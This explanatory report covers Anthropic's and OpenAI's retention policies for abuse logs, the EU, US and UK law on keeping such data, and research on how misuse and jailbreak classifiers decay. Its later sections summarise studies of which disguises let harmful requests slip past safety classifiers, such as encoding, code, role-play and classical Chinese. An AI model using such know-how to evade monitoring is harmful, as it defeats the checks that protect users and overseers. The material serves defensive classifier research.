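In June, Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". By late July, it had rewritten the description of those cases and of who could read the data.

| | June 9 | Late July |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days | It is part of a safety investigation, or the law requires it | Automated safety systems have flagged it, or the law requires it |
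| When staff may read conversations | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a controlled path, for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Limits on reviewers' tools | No export, copying or downloading | None listed |

The first change matters most for deletion, because a flag only requires a score above a threshold, while someone normally has to decide to open an investigation. Under the July wording, a false alarm is enough to keep a harmless conversation past the 30 days.

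The condition for human review also no longer includes the word "serious", and a flag is now only one example of what can lead to review. The July text no longer mentions the ban on exporting conversations, but that doesn't prove Anthropic lifted it.

Anthropic still calls the exceptions "rare", but their frequency depends on what counts as a flag. Fable 5 had a fallback in up to 5% of sessions at launch, so if every fallback counts, the exceptions would cover many harmless conversations. They would cover very few if only the most serious alerts count.

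As of December, Anthropic's main description of the policy still uses the July wording. But a second help page, *Covered Models*, makes an exception only for data under "a safety investigation", as the June wording did. It also gives 30 days as the minimum storage period, while the main page says data is deleted after 30 days. A customer reading both could not be sure whether a false alarm extends storage.

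Records kept only for an investigation would mostly be real attacks. The wider exception is useful for improving classifiers because it keeps everything flagged, including false alarms, which are valuable as harmless training examples. But false alarms are also the conversations that customers have the best reason to want deleted.

One June complaint did lead to a change. By late July, Anthropic stated on its policy page that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. AWS now calls the setting for sharing data with model developers a legacy option and shares nothing through it. Customers must instead turn on a setting that lets AWS itself keep and review their Fable traffic, or Bedrock blocks their requests to the Fable models.

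### OpenAI keeps zero retention, and Anthropic makes an exception

In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". It also saw a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted the report on August 19, the day OpenAI announced that it would not adopt a similar rule.

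OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its frontier models to eligible business customers. Consumers on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans don't get it. OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI staff, and planned to begin rolling it out in September.

On September 1, Anthropic announced EFS and said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the change alongside the launch of Fable 5.1 and a price cut.

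Anthropic's temporary ZDR covered Fable, not Mythos, and only for eligible customers, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Everyone else stayed under the June policy, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirms this for non-enterprise subscribers. Anthropic limits the temporary ZDR to a customer's own internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

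Anthropic had called retention essential in August, but less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement it was offering Fable to some customers without retention. The offer covers only internal applications, whose users are mostly employees of a known company rather than anonymous members of the public, which makes the change less inconsistent. Still, customer pressure is the simpler explanation. PYMNTS notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

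### The case for storing, and the case against

The two companies make the same main safety argument, that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic also cites stolen credentials. When an attacker uses a real customer's account, the provider may need a record of that account's normal activity to notice anything odd. Stolen credentials also weaken the argument that a reputable bank needs no monitoring, because the person using the bank's account may not work there.

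The customers' strongest argument is that much of the data isn't theirs to share. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports. Strict rules govern who may see each of these. A company that lets a new vendor store such data may also have to notify its own customers and update its contracts. According to Anthropic, enterprises were used to monitoring their own staff for security risks and wanted help doing the same for AI agents, but many wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, trained and cleared for the material.

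So the dispute was largely about who holds the logs and who reads them, which is why both companies could move toward automated monitoring of data that the customer controls. It remains unclear how much a customer's ZDR reduces safety in the meantime. In its September announcement, Anthropic cited "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but didn't say how many attacks it had found in stored logs after the live classifiers had missed them. That count would be the most direct measure of how much retention adds to safety.

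Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic and can still enforce its usage rules, but it doesn't store unflagged requests. Once the model has answered one, Anthropic can't compare it with later requests, give it to an annotator, or score it again with a better classifier. Anthropic may still keep flagged requests, which are the attempts its classifiers already catch, but it has no record of the attempts they miss.

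Providers can keep classifier scores longer than the text that was scored. Under the older terms mentioned above, Anthropic kept the scores for seven years. But a provider can't train a new classifier on old scores without the requests they belong to.

### Where things stand

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, it added both to the list of Covered Models, so the 30-day rule remains the default for its most capable models. It has since extended the temporary ZDR arrangement to Fable 5.2 for eligible customers, but may change or withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse.

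On November 23, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This option, EFS, was in public beta by November 25. It worked on Anthropic's platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

Anthropic says only that the temporary ZDR lasts "for a limited time", but on Bedrock, eligible customers have it through December 31, 2026. After that date, AWS will keep all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. A Bedrock customer that can't accept this has to set up EFS by that date or use a model outside the rule, such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS stores nothing.

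## What does the law forbid, and what does it require, to be kept?

A customer's permission to store its traffic doesn't by itself make the storage legal. Conversations often contain details about people who never gave permission, such as patients, employees and the targets of an attack, and data protection law gives those people rights of their own. Criminal law also forbids possessing some kinds of material. But a court or a statute can force a provider to keep data it promised to delete.

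| Rule | What it covers | Effect on training a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Information about identifiable people | Shortens the data's life, and allows reuse only if necessary |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Images, including realistic generated ones | Bars ordinary collection, but requires a year's storage of what a provider reports |
| EU exemption for voluntary scanning | Private messages and webmail | Allows up to 12 months' storage, but not reuse for training |
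| UK law on child sexual abuse material | Images, and written advice on abuse | Bars most of the data, with a planned defence for authorised testers |
| US children's privacy rule (the Alexa case) | Data from children under 13 | Shortens the data's life |
| 2025 court order against OpenAI | ChatGPT and API outputs | Required storage, but not for reuse |
| EU AI Act | Event logs of high-risk systems | Will require at least six months' storage, and leaves reuse to data protection law |

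### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. Abuse logs nearly always contain such information, because the provider can usually link a conversation to an account and the text may name a victim. The provider is normally a "processor" of its business customers' traffic, which means it may use the data only as the customer instructs. If the provider decides to train its own classifier on that traffic, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal justification.

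The likeliest justification is a legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in December 2024 how this works for AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a controller must show three things:

- its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative
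- it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive way exists
- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own

A misuse classifier should meet the first condition easily, since the EDPB's examples include detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection. The second is harder to meet, because the EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a company can achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The legal case for using real logs therefore depends partly on how well the substitutes work.

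It is less clear how good a substitute has to be. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive alternative would work "just as effectively". But it also cites a 2008 opinion by an adviser to the EU's top court, in a case about a German register of foreign residents, that set a lower standard for the alternative: "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Under the lower standard, a regulator could point to the success of Cunningham and colleagues' synthetic training data and conclude that Anthropic had no need for real logs. Under the EDPB's own wording, the improvement those researchers expected from more realistic data could justify using some real logs, provided Anthropic could demonstrate the improvement.

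Data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than the purpose requires, also affects which logs a provider can use. A few hundred flagged conversations with names removed are easier to justify than a large random sample of mostly harmless traffic, even though providers need such a sample to find the misuse that a classifier misses. Replacing names with codes helps, because the EDPB accepts that such safeguards can help show that the processing is necessary, even when they do not make the data fully anonymous.

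In the third step, regulators weigh how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the people concerned and whether they could reasonably expect this use. A consumer who has read that flagged chats may be used to train safety systems has more reason to expect it than a hospital patient whose doctor pasted their record into a chat. The EDPB recognises that identifying harmful content can protect people's rights, but warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves.

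### Reuse, deletion and suspected crimes

Purpose limitation means that a company must state why it collects personal data and may reuse the data only for a compatible purpose. To judge compatibility, Article 6 of the GDPR requires companies to consider, among other things, how closely the two purposes are linked and how sensitive the data is. Training a classifier on conversations kept to investigate the same kind of abuse is much closer to the original purpose than training a general chatbot on them. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB's opinion does not cover compatibility or specially protected data such as health information. A provider can avoid much of the doubt about compatibility by naming safety training as a purpose from the start. Anthropic's policy on training data lists user conversations flagged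 for breaking its rules as a source.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires a company to delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs the data for its purpose. Neither the GDPR nor Anthropic's policy sets a number of days. The policy bases the period on factors such as how long models trained on the data stay in service and how long the company may need to explain a model's behaviour, which could be years. Keeping a small labelled set in active use for that long is easier to justify than keeping a large pool of unread traffic that might be useful someday.

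People also have a right to erasure, which lets them ask a company to delete their data when, for example, it no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. If the company relies on legitimate interest, they also have a right to object because of their particular situation. The company must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A provider would have a strong argument for keeping a record of a serious attack while it investigates, but a much weaker one for keeping a harmless conversation that a classifier flagged by mistake.

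Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may process data about criminal offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A legitimate interest alone is therefore not enough. When an abuse label brings a conversation under this rule is uncertain. A request for ransomware raises only a suspicion of crime, and may come from a researcher. But a file that links a named person to the label "attempted extortion" looks much more like offence data than the same text without the account details. UK law is clearer, because it explicitly covers alleged offences and allows some processing to prevent or detect unlawful acts. A provider can reduce the problem by removing account details before anyone labels the text, though the text itself may still identify the user.

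### When the data has already trained a model

Deleting the logs doesn't necessarily end a provider's obligations. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data from it, either by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case and can consider who has access, so an internal classifier may need less testing than a model anyone can download. A classifier that returns only a score reveals little through queries, but whether it still holds deleted data is partly a technical question.

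Whether a trained model is anonymous matters most if the company broke the law during training. If the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the breach shouldn't affect later use. An anonymous classifier would still process personal data when it scored new conversations, so the GDPR would apply to that scoring, but the earlier breach shouldn't make it unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the breach also affects its use.

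In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A classifier team that received coded conversations without the key could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to its work. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt that definition. The proposed AI provision also included an unconditional right to object, which an attacker could have used to have an attack removed from a training set, whatever the provider's reasons for keeping it.

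### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

For most harms, a provider that obtains data lawfully may at least look at it, but possessing images of child sexual abuse is itself a crime. US federal law also covers generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. The law gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a training set needs far more images.

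Red-teaming carries the same risk, because a tester who gets a model to produce such an image has created illegal material, even if the aim was to test the safeguards. Text is less restricted in the United States because the federal definition of child sexual abuse material covers only visual depictions, although some text may break obscenity laws. OpenAI could therefore train its moderation classifier on text containing sexual content involving minors.

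US law also requires providers to keep some abuse data. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. After reporting, the provider must preserve the reported content for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act of 2024. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material.

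OpenAI keeps flagged images, even from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because of the reporting duty. If staff confirm the suspicion, the company reports the image, which starts the one-year preservation period. OpenAI says it keeps these images for review and reporting, but doesn't mention training.

The statute lets a provider keep reported material for longer than a year to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. That wording might cover work on a classifier, but it doesn't mention training, and a company that relied on its own reading would be taking a serious risk. The safer tool is a hash, a digital fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the image. A provider can compare uploads with a list of hashes of known abuse images without possessing the originals. But with hashes a provider can find only images that have already been identified, and can't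 train a classifier to recognise new ones.

This limit is becoming more important. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) cites a European Commission figure that reports of newly created material rose more than 200-fold in three years, with AI misuse as one factor.

### The EU's temporary exemption

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies that voluntarily scan them for child sexual abuse need an exemption. The old one expired on April 3, 2026. The Commission had proposed extending it for two years, but the European Parliament wanted a shorter extension with a narrower scope, and talks between lawmakers failed. In the final vote, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy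 derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the expiry that they would continue scanning.

In July, the Parliament accepted a new exemption after excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Member states gave final approval on July 23, according to MLex (2026). The exemption runs until April 3, 2028.

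The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) is unusually specific about storage. When a company identifies suspected abuse, it may store the messages and related data for five purposes only:

- reporting the suspected abuse
- blocking or suspending the user
- creating a hash of material it has reliably identified
- letting the user challenge the decision
- answering lawful requests from the authorities

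The company must delete the data once it no longer needs the data for one of these purposes, and after 12 months at the latest. Training a classifier isn't one of them, so the company can turn a confirmed image into a hash but can't use the image to train a classifier to find similar ones.

The recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, call for innocent messages to be deleted even sooner. A company should delete them immediately when it finds no suspected abuse, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). It therefore loses the false alarms that would help it reduce future mistakes, yet the same regulation requires it to keep errors to a minimum and publish its false positive figures every year.

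The exemption covers services such as messaging and webmail and doesn't mention chatbots. A conversation between one person and a language model is probably outside its scope, because the underlying rules concern communication between people. If so, the provider doesn't need the exemption, but the GDPR and national criminal law still apply. A classifier that scans messages between users of a chat app would need the exemption. The Council of the EU's text requires technology that scans written messages to detect only patterns pointing to possible abuse and to be unable to "deduce the substance of the content". It's hard to see how a modern language model used as a classifier could satisfy that.

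### The UK's planned defence for testers

In the UK, it is illegal to create or possess AI-generated child sexual abuse images. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could produce such images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers couldn't identify failed safeguards or check whether a repair had worked.

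The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, gives the government power to create a defence for authorised testers. The memorandum, written while the Act was still a bill, describes a scheme that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. A minister could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it. Companies that broke the conditions could face a fine.

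The Act alone doesn't protect a tester because it only gives the minister a power to act, according to the UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A company can rely on the defence only after Parliament approves regulations and the minister authorises the company. Even then, the company may only test whether a technology can create prohibited material. The memorandum's definition of this activity doesn't mention training a classifier on what the tests produce.

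The Act also makes it riskier to produce synthetic examples. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it will be an offence to make or adapt a program for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. But a safety team that fine-tuned a model to produce illegal training images would be doing what section 72 describes, and would have to prove a defence, such as that it acted to prevent or detect crime.

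UK law also restricts text. It is already an offence to possess written advice on sexually abusing children, and section 75 extends this to advice on creating abuse images. If a jailbreak got a model to produce such advice, the output would be an ideal training example but might be illegal to possess. People with a legitimate reason to possess the material have a defence, but the Act doesn't specify whether training a classifier is a legitimate reason.

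The new Scottish version of the offence also exempts online services that store what a user has provided, if they promptly remove it once they know what it is. A provider that kept the text for training would not meet that condition, and a model's answer is arguably not something the user provided. Sections 72 and 75 did not take effect when the Act became law, and they were not among the parts the government brought into force on June 29.

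### Amazon and the Alexa recordings

A company can break the law by keeping an ordinary recording for too long. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, and of failing to delete some transcripts after parents asked. Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. The US rule on children's online privacy allows companies to keep data from children under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. The FTC did not accept improving an algorithm as a reason to keep recordings forever.

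Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices in a settlement that also barred it from creating or improving a data product with voice recordings that users had asked it to delete. The restriction matters for classifiers because it covered later development as well as the stored files.

The case is still weak evidence about safety training. Amazon settled, so no court ruled on its argument, and improving speech recognition is a less urgent reason to store data than stopping attacks. But the case does show that a possible need for training data is unlikely to justify keeping children's data indefinitely. The FTC has since amended the rule to expressly ban indefinite retention and require a written policy with a deadline for deletion. Companies had until April 2026 to comply.

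### When the law compels storage

In May 2025, two years after the Alexa settlement, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted conversations might contain copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but a district judge upheld it in June.

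The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without ZDR. According to OpenAI, it did not affect Enterprise, Edu or ZDR traffic. The company stored the saved data separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI therefore held a huge collection of real traffic for months, but its safety researchers could not use it as a new training set.

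In October 2025, the court ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations, effective September 26. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule for most new data but had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Customers who worry that stored logs may reach outsiders can cite that decision, even though it required privacy protections.

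The EU's AI Act will require routine storage, but of a narrower kind. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

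An event log might record when the system ran, which version ran and whether someone overrode the result, without keeping a full transcript. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act just because someone could misuse it. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but this duty doesn't cover all traffic.

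None of these duties gives a provider a general right to train on the logs. For example, a recruitment company that uses a language model under zero data retention (ZDR) can meet the six-month rule by keeping the logs on its own servers, where the model's provider can't use them to improve a classifier.

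## What goes wrong when fresh abuse data is missing?

A provider that can't store or train on its traffic faces two problems. In a cold start, it has no real examples of a harm because the harm, the product, or the model's ability to help with the harm is new. Under distribution shift, it has real examples, but users and attackers have since changed their behaviour. Deletion rules cause the second problem but only prolong the first, because even a complete archive contains no examples of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

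### Starting with no examples

Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a misuse classifier to businesses, has had both problems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new kinds of threat required an update to the classifier between April and June 2026. Of the six it describes in detail, three disguised familiar harms in a new form and three were harms the classifier had never learned. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, measured mostly on real customer traffic.

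| Threat | What was new | F1 in March | F1 after its update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | Form | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Role-play framing | Form | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | Form | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Content | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Content | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Content | 52.4 | 98.6 |

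Low starting scores are unsurprising because the company chose threats that had already escaped detection. The updates relied on synthetic data, but each began with at least 30 confirmed examples, which someone first had to find and keep.

The classifier both missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of harmful requests that used role-play, but it also flagged 67% of harmless prompts written in the same style. A provider without recent examples may therefore first learn of the problem from ordinary users' complaints.

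New content is harder to spot than new form. An encoded or oddly worded prompt looks unusual, but a request for gambling tips looks like any other question. Ming and colleagues tried an existing anomaly detector, and it never reacted to either kind of misinformation. Their own system measures how far a conversation's meaning is from anything in the training set. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) and averages the distance to the ten nearest training examples x′:

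s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data, groups similar ones, and sends any group of 30 or more to a human team. It can find a harm that nobody has named yet, but only if the provider is allowed to store conversations until 30 similar ones accumulate and then read them. Sangfor learned of most such gaps from customers, such as a bank that reported gambling requests. Under zero data retention (ZDR), customer reports may be the only one of these two methods that still works.

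A classifier can also face a cold start on a familiar harm when it moves to a new product. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 safety classifiers across eight domains and found clear specialisation. Two from the Granite Guardian series did consistently well on formal text about human resources, finance and education. A provider that chose a classifier because it worked well at a bank would have little reason to expect the same results on a gaming site.

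### Three kinds of change

Even good training examples can go out of date. If x is a piece of traffic and y is its correct label, three things can change: what users ask, p(x); how common misuse is, p(y); and what the policy counts as misuse, p(y | x).

User requests change when attackers invent jailbreaks, and also when harmless users start pasting in whole code repositories or giving agents long tasks. The classifier then has to score text unlike anything it was trained on.

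As the earlier examples showed, precision changes with prevalence. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that in October 2026 language models uncovered critical vulnerabilities in foundational software, and that cyberattacks generally increased. Suppose a surge like that raised the prevalence of misuse from 0.04% to 0.4%. The precision of a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would rise from 26% to 78%. The provider would have to notice the surge to know that it could lower the threshold and catch more attacks without wasting most of its reviewers' time.

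A policy change makes some old labels wrong even though the text is the same. After Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, for example, some requests that had been classed as harmful were classed as harmless. A provider that still has the text can relabel it under the new rules, but one that kept only labels and scores cannot. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark for policy changes that tests image classifiers on policy definitions held out of training.

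### JailbreaksOverTime

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a classifier becomes outdated when jailbreaks change. Privacy restrictions ruled out provider traffic, which they considered the most accurate test, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from public sources, all dated between February and December 2023.

Piet and colleagues took the harmless queries from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. They took about 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked these by hand. The other 3,000 came from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers recovered the vote counts from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half of the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would find first.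 The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

A small Llama language model was trained as a classifier on the first month of data, using human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They also tried self-training. Each week, the current classifier labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. For comparison, they ran the same weekly updates with human labels for every prompt.

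| Classifier | Period tested | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | All | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | All | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | All | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained once, on the first month | Last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

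Self-training did as well as having people label every prompt. Over the whole period, it cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at the stricter false positive rate. Results varied between training runs, so the 4% is uncertain by about two points either way, but the improvement is still clear.

### When a classifier can teach itself

Self-training works when attacks change gradually, because the classifier only has to score each new variant above the threshold to label it correctly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a popular jailbreak scores 0.95 and a reworded version scores 0.7. The classifier labels the reworded version harmful, trains on it, and becomes more confident about that wording. It might then give 0.7 to a further variant that the original classifier would have scored at 0.4 and missed.

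If attackers go straight to the last variant, the original classifier labels it harmless. Retraining on that label makes the next classifier more confident in the same mistake. Piet and colleagues tested this weakness with two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a test model, the self-trained classifier caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

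A second system, active monitoring, handles such cases by checking what a prompt does rather than how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts how many types of harm appear in the answers. This caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of jailbreak and 79% of the other. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful output at a 1% false positive rate, but only 81.5% of all attempts. It could in principle run before a provider discards the prompt, though analysts would still have to read what it finds.

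Self-training also depends on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 0.2% for weekly human labelling. When it retrained only every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as with no retraining. At a 1% false positive rate, even weekly self-training that started from one week of labels did slightly worse than no retraining.

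Weekly retraining also required many stored prompts, because each update used everything collected since the start. To reduce computation, the researchers tried retraining on only the half of the data where the classifier was least certain. At a 1% false positive rate, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly higher than with no retraining. The easy examples had apparently helped keep wrong labels from dominating the training data. Under ZDR, a provider has no such collection. A 30-day log allows enough time to label each week's prompts, but the examples then expire.

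### Why real traffic may be harder

JailbreaksOverTime makes self-training look safer than it would be for a provider today, partly because its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks are repeated draws from only 76 distinct ones. The same jailbreak text recurs with different requests attached, so the classifier had many chances to learn each jailbreak.

Jailbreaks make up 17% of the dataset, so a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate and 99.7% recall would correctly mark about 3,890 prompts as harmful and wrongly mark about 20. But if only 0.04% of a million prompts were misuse, the same classifier would correctly mark about 400 and wrongly mark about 1,000. Roughly seven in ten of the examples labeled harmful in the next training set would then be harmless. A provider could require a higher score before accepting a label, but that would exclude many of the new variants it most needs.

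The data is from 2023 and covers only single-turn attacks with jailbreaks that work for many requests. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the classifier or don't adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt has an incentive to make the kind of sudden change that self-training can't follow. They could also try to corrupt the training data, which is one reason Ming and colleagues have people confirm each new threat. Sangfor's 15 threats in about two months suggest that a classifier now needs frequent updates, although that count isn't comparable with the drift in the 2023 data.

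### How classifiers do on unfamiliar traffic

Ordinary tests can hide this weakness because the training and test examples come from the same sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In a standard test, which mixes the datasets before splitting them, a probe on a Llama model scored an AUC of 0.996, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

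This is partly because the probes learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can get the right answer from formatting alone. JailbreaksOverTime poses a similar risk, because its harmless queries all come from WildChat and nearly all its jailbreaks come from elsewhere.

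New wording can cause a much larger drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, an open safety classifier, was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% accurate on 145 prompts written for the study. With so few prompts, the second figure could be off by about eight points, far less than the 57-point gap. But the new prompts hid requests behind professional-sounding reasons, so they were probably harder as well as newer.

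*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the open classifier LlamaGuard-8B on the same 100 harmful requests in different forms. It caught 72% of them in plain language, 50% when they were wrapped in a template, 20% when they were hidden in code and 12% when they were encoded. The requests were otherwise the same, so the disguise alone explains the difference.

*ToxicChat* (2023) collected prompts that people had sent to an open chatbot and found that classifiers trained on earlier toxicity datasets did poorly on them. OpenAI had already found the same with its own production traffic.

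Classifiers now also have to score new kinds of input, such as retrieved documents and records of agents at work. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to a user's prompt changed the verdicts of input classifiers in 10.9% of cases on average, and most changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. *UniGuard* (2026) points to a possible reason. A classifier that can judge prompts and answers does not naturally represent the same case in a similar way when it appears in another format, such as an agent's record.

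A different classifier design can sometimes make up for missing fresh data. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of attacks in very long ones. Training it on long prompts cut this to 1.34% but was 22 times as expensive. A different design, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed only 3.03% after training on short prompts alone. Google DeepMind could prepare for longer prompts because it knew they were coming and could make test cases by adding attacks to large amounts of code. Changes in what attackers try are much harder to anticipate.

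### What real sessions added

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI tested how much realistic data helps by training a cyber-misuse probe on each of two similarly sized sets of agent sessions. One set contained only synthetic attack campaigns, while the other also included sessions from deployment and from outside vendors. They scored the probe only at false positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

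| Training data | Score on synthetic sessions | Score on deployment and vendor sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Synthetic, deployment and vendor | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A developer with only synthetic test data would have preferred the first probe, although it did far worse on the sessions from outside the campaign. Varying the synthetic data would not have exposed the problem either. The researchers varied which model generated the sessions, whether the tools really ran, and how directly the user asked for harm, but in five of six comparisons, training under one condition and testing under the other changed the score by at most 0.012.

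Harmful sessions in deployment traffic were still harder to detect than synthetic ones, even after the probe had trained on deployment traffic. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the final probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. When the limit was raised to 5%, it caught 97.8% of the synthetic sessions and 92.5% of the deployment sessions, so most of the difference came from sessions that scored near the threshold.

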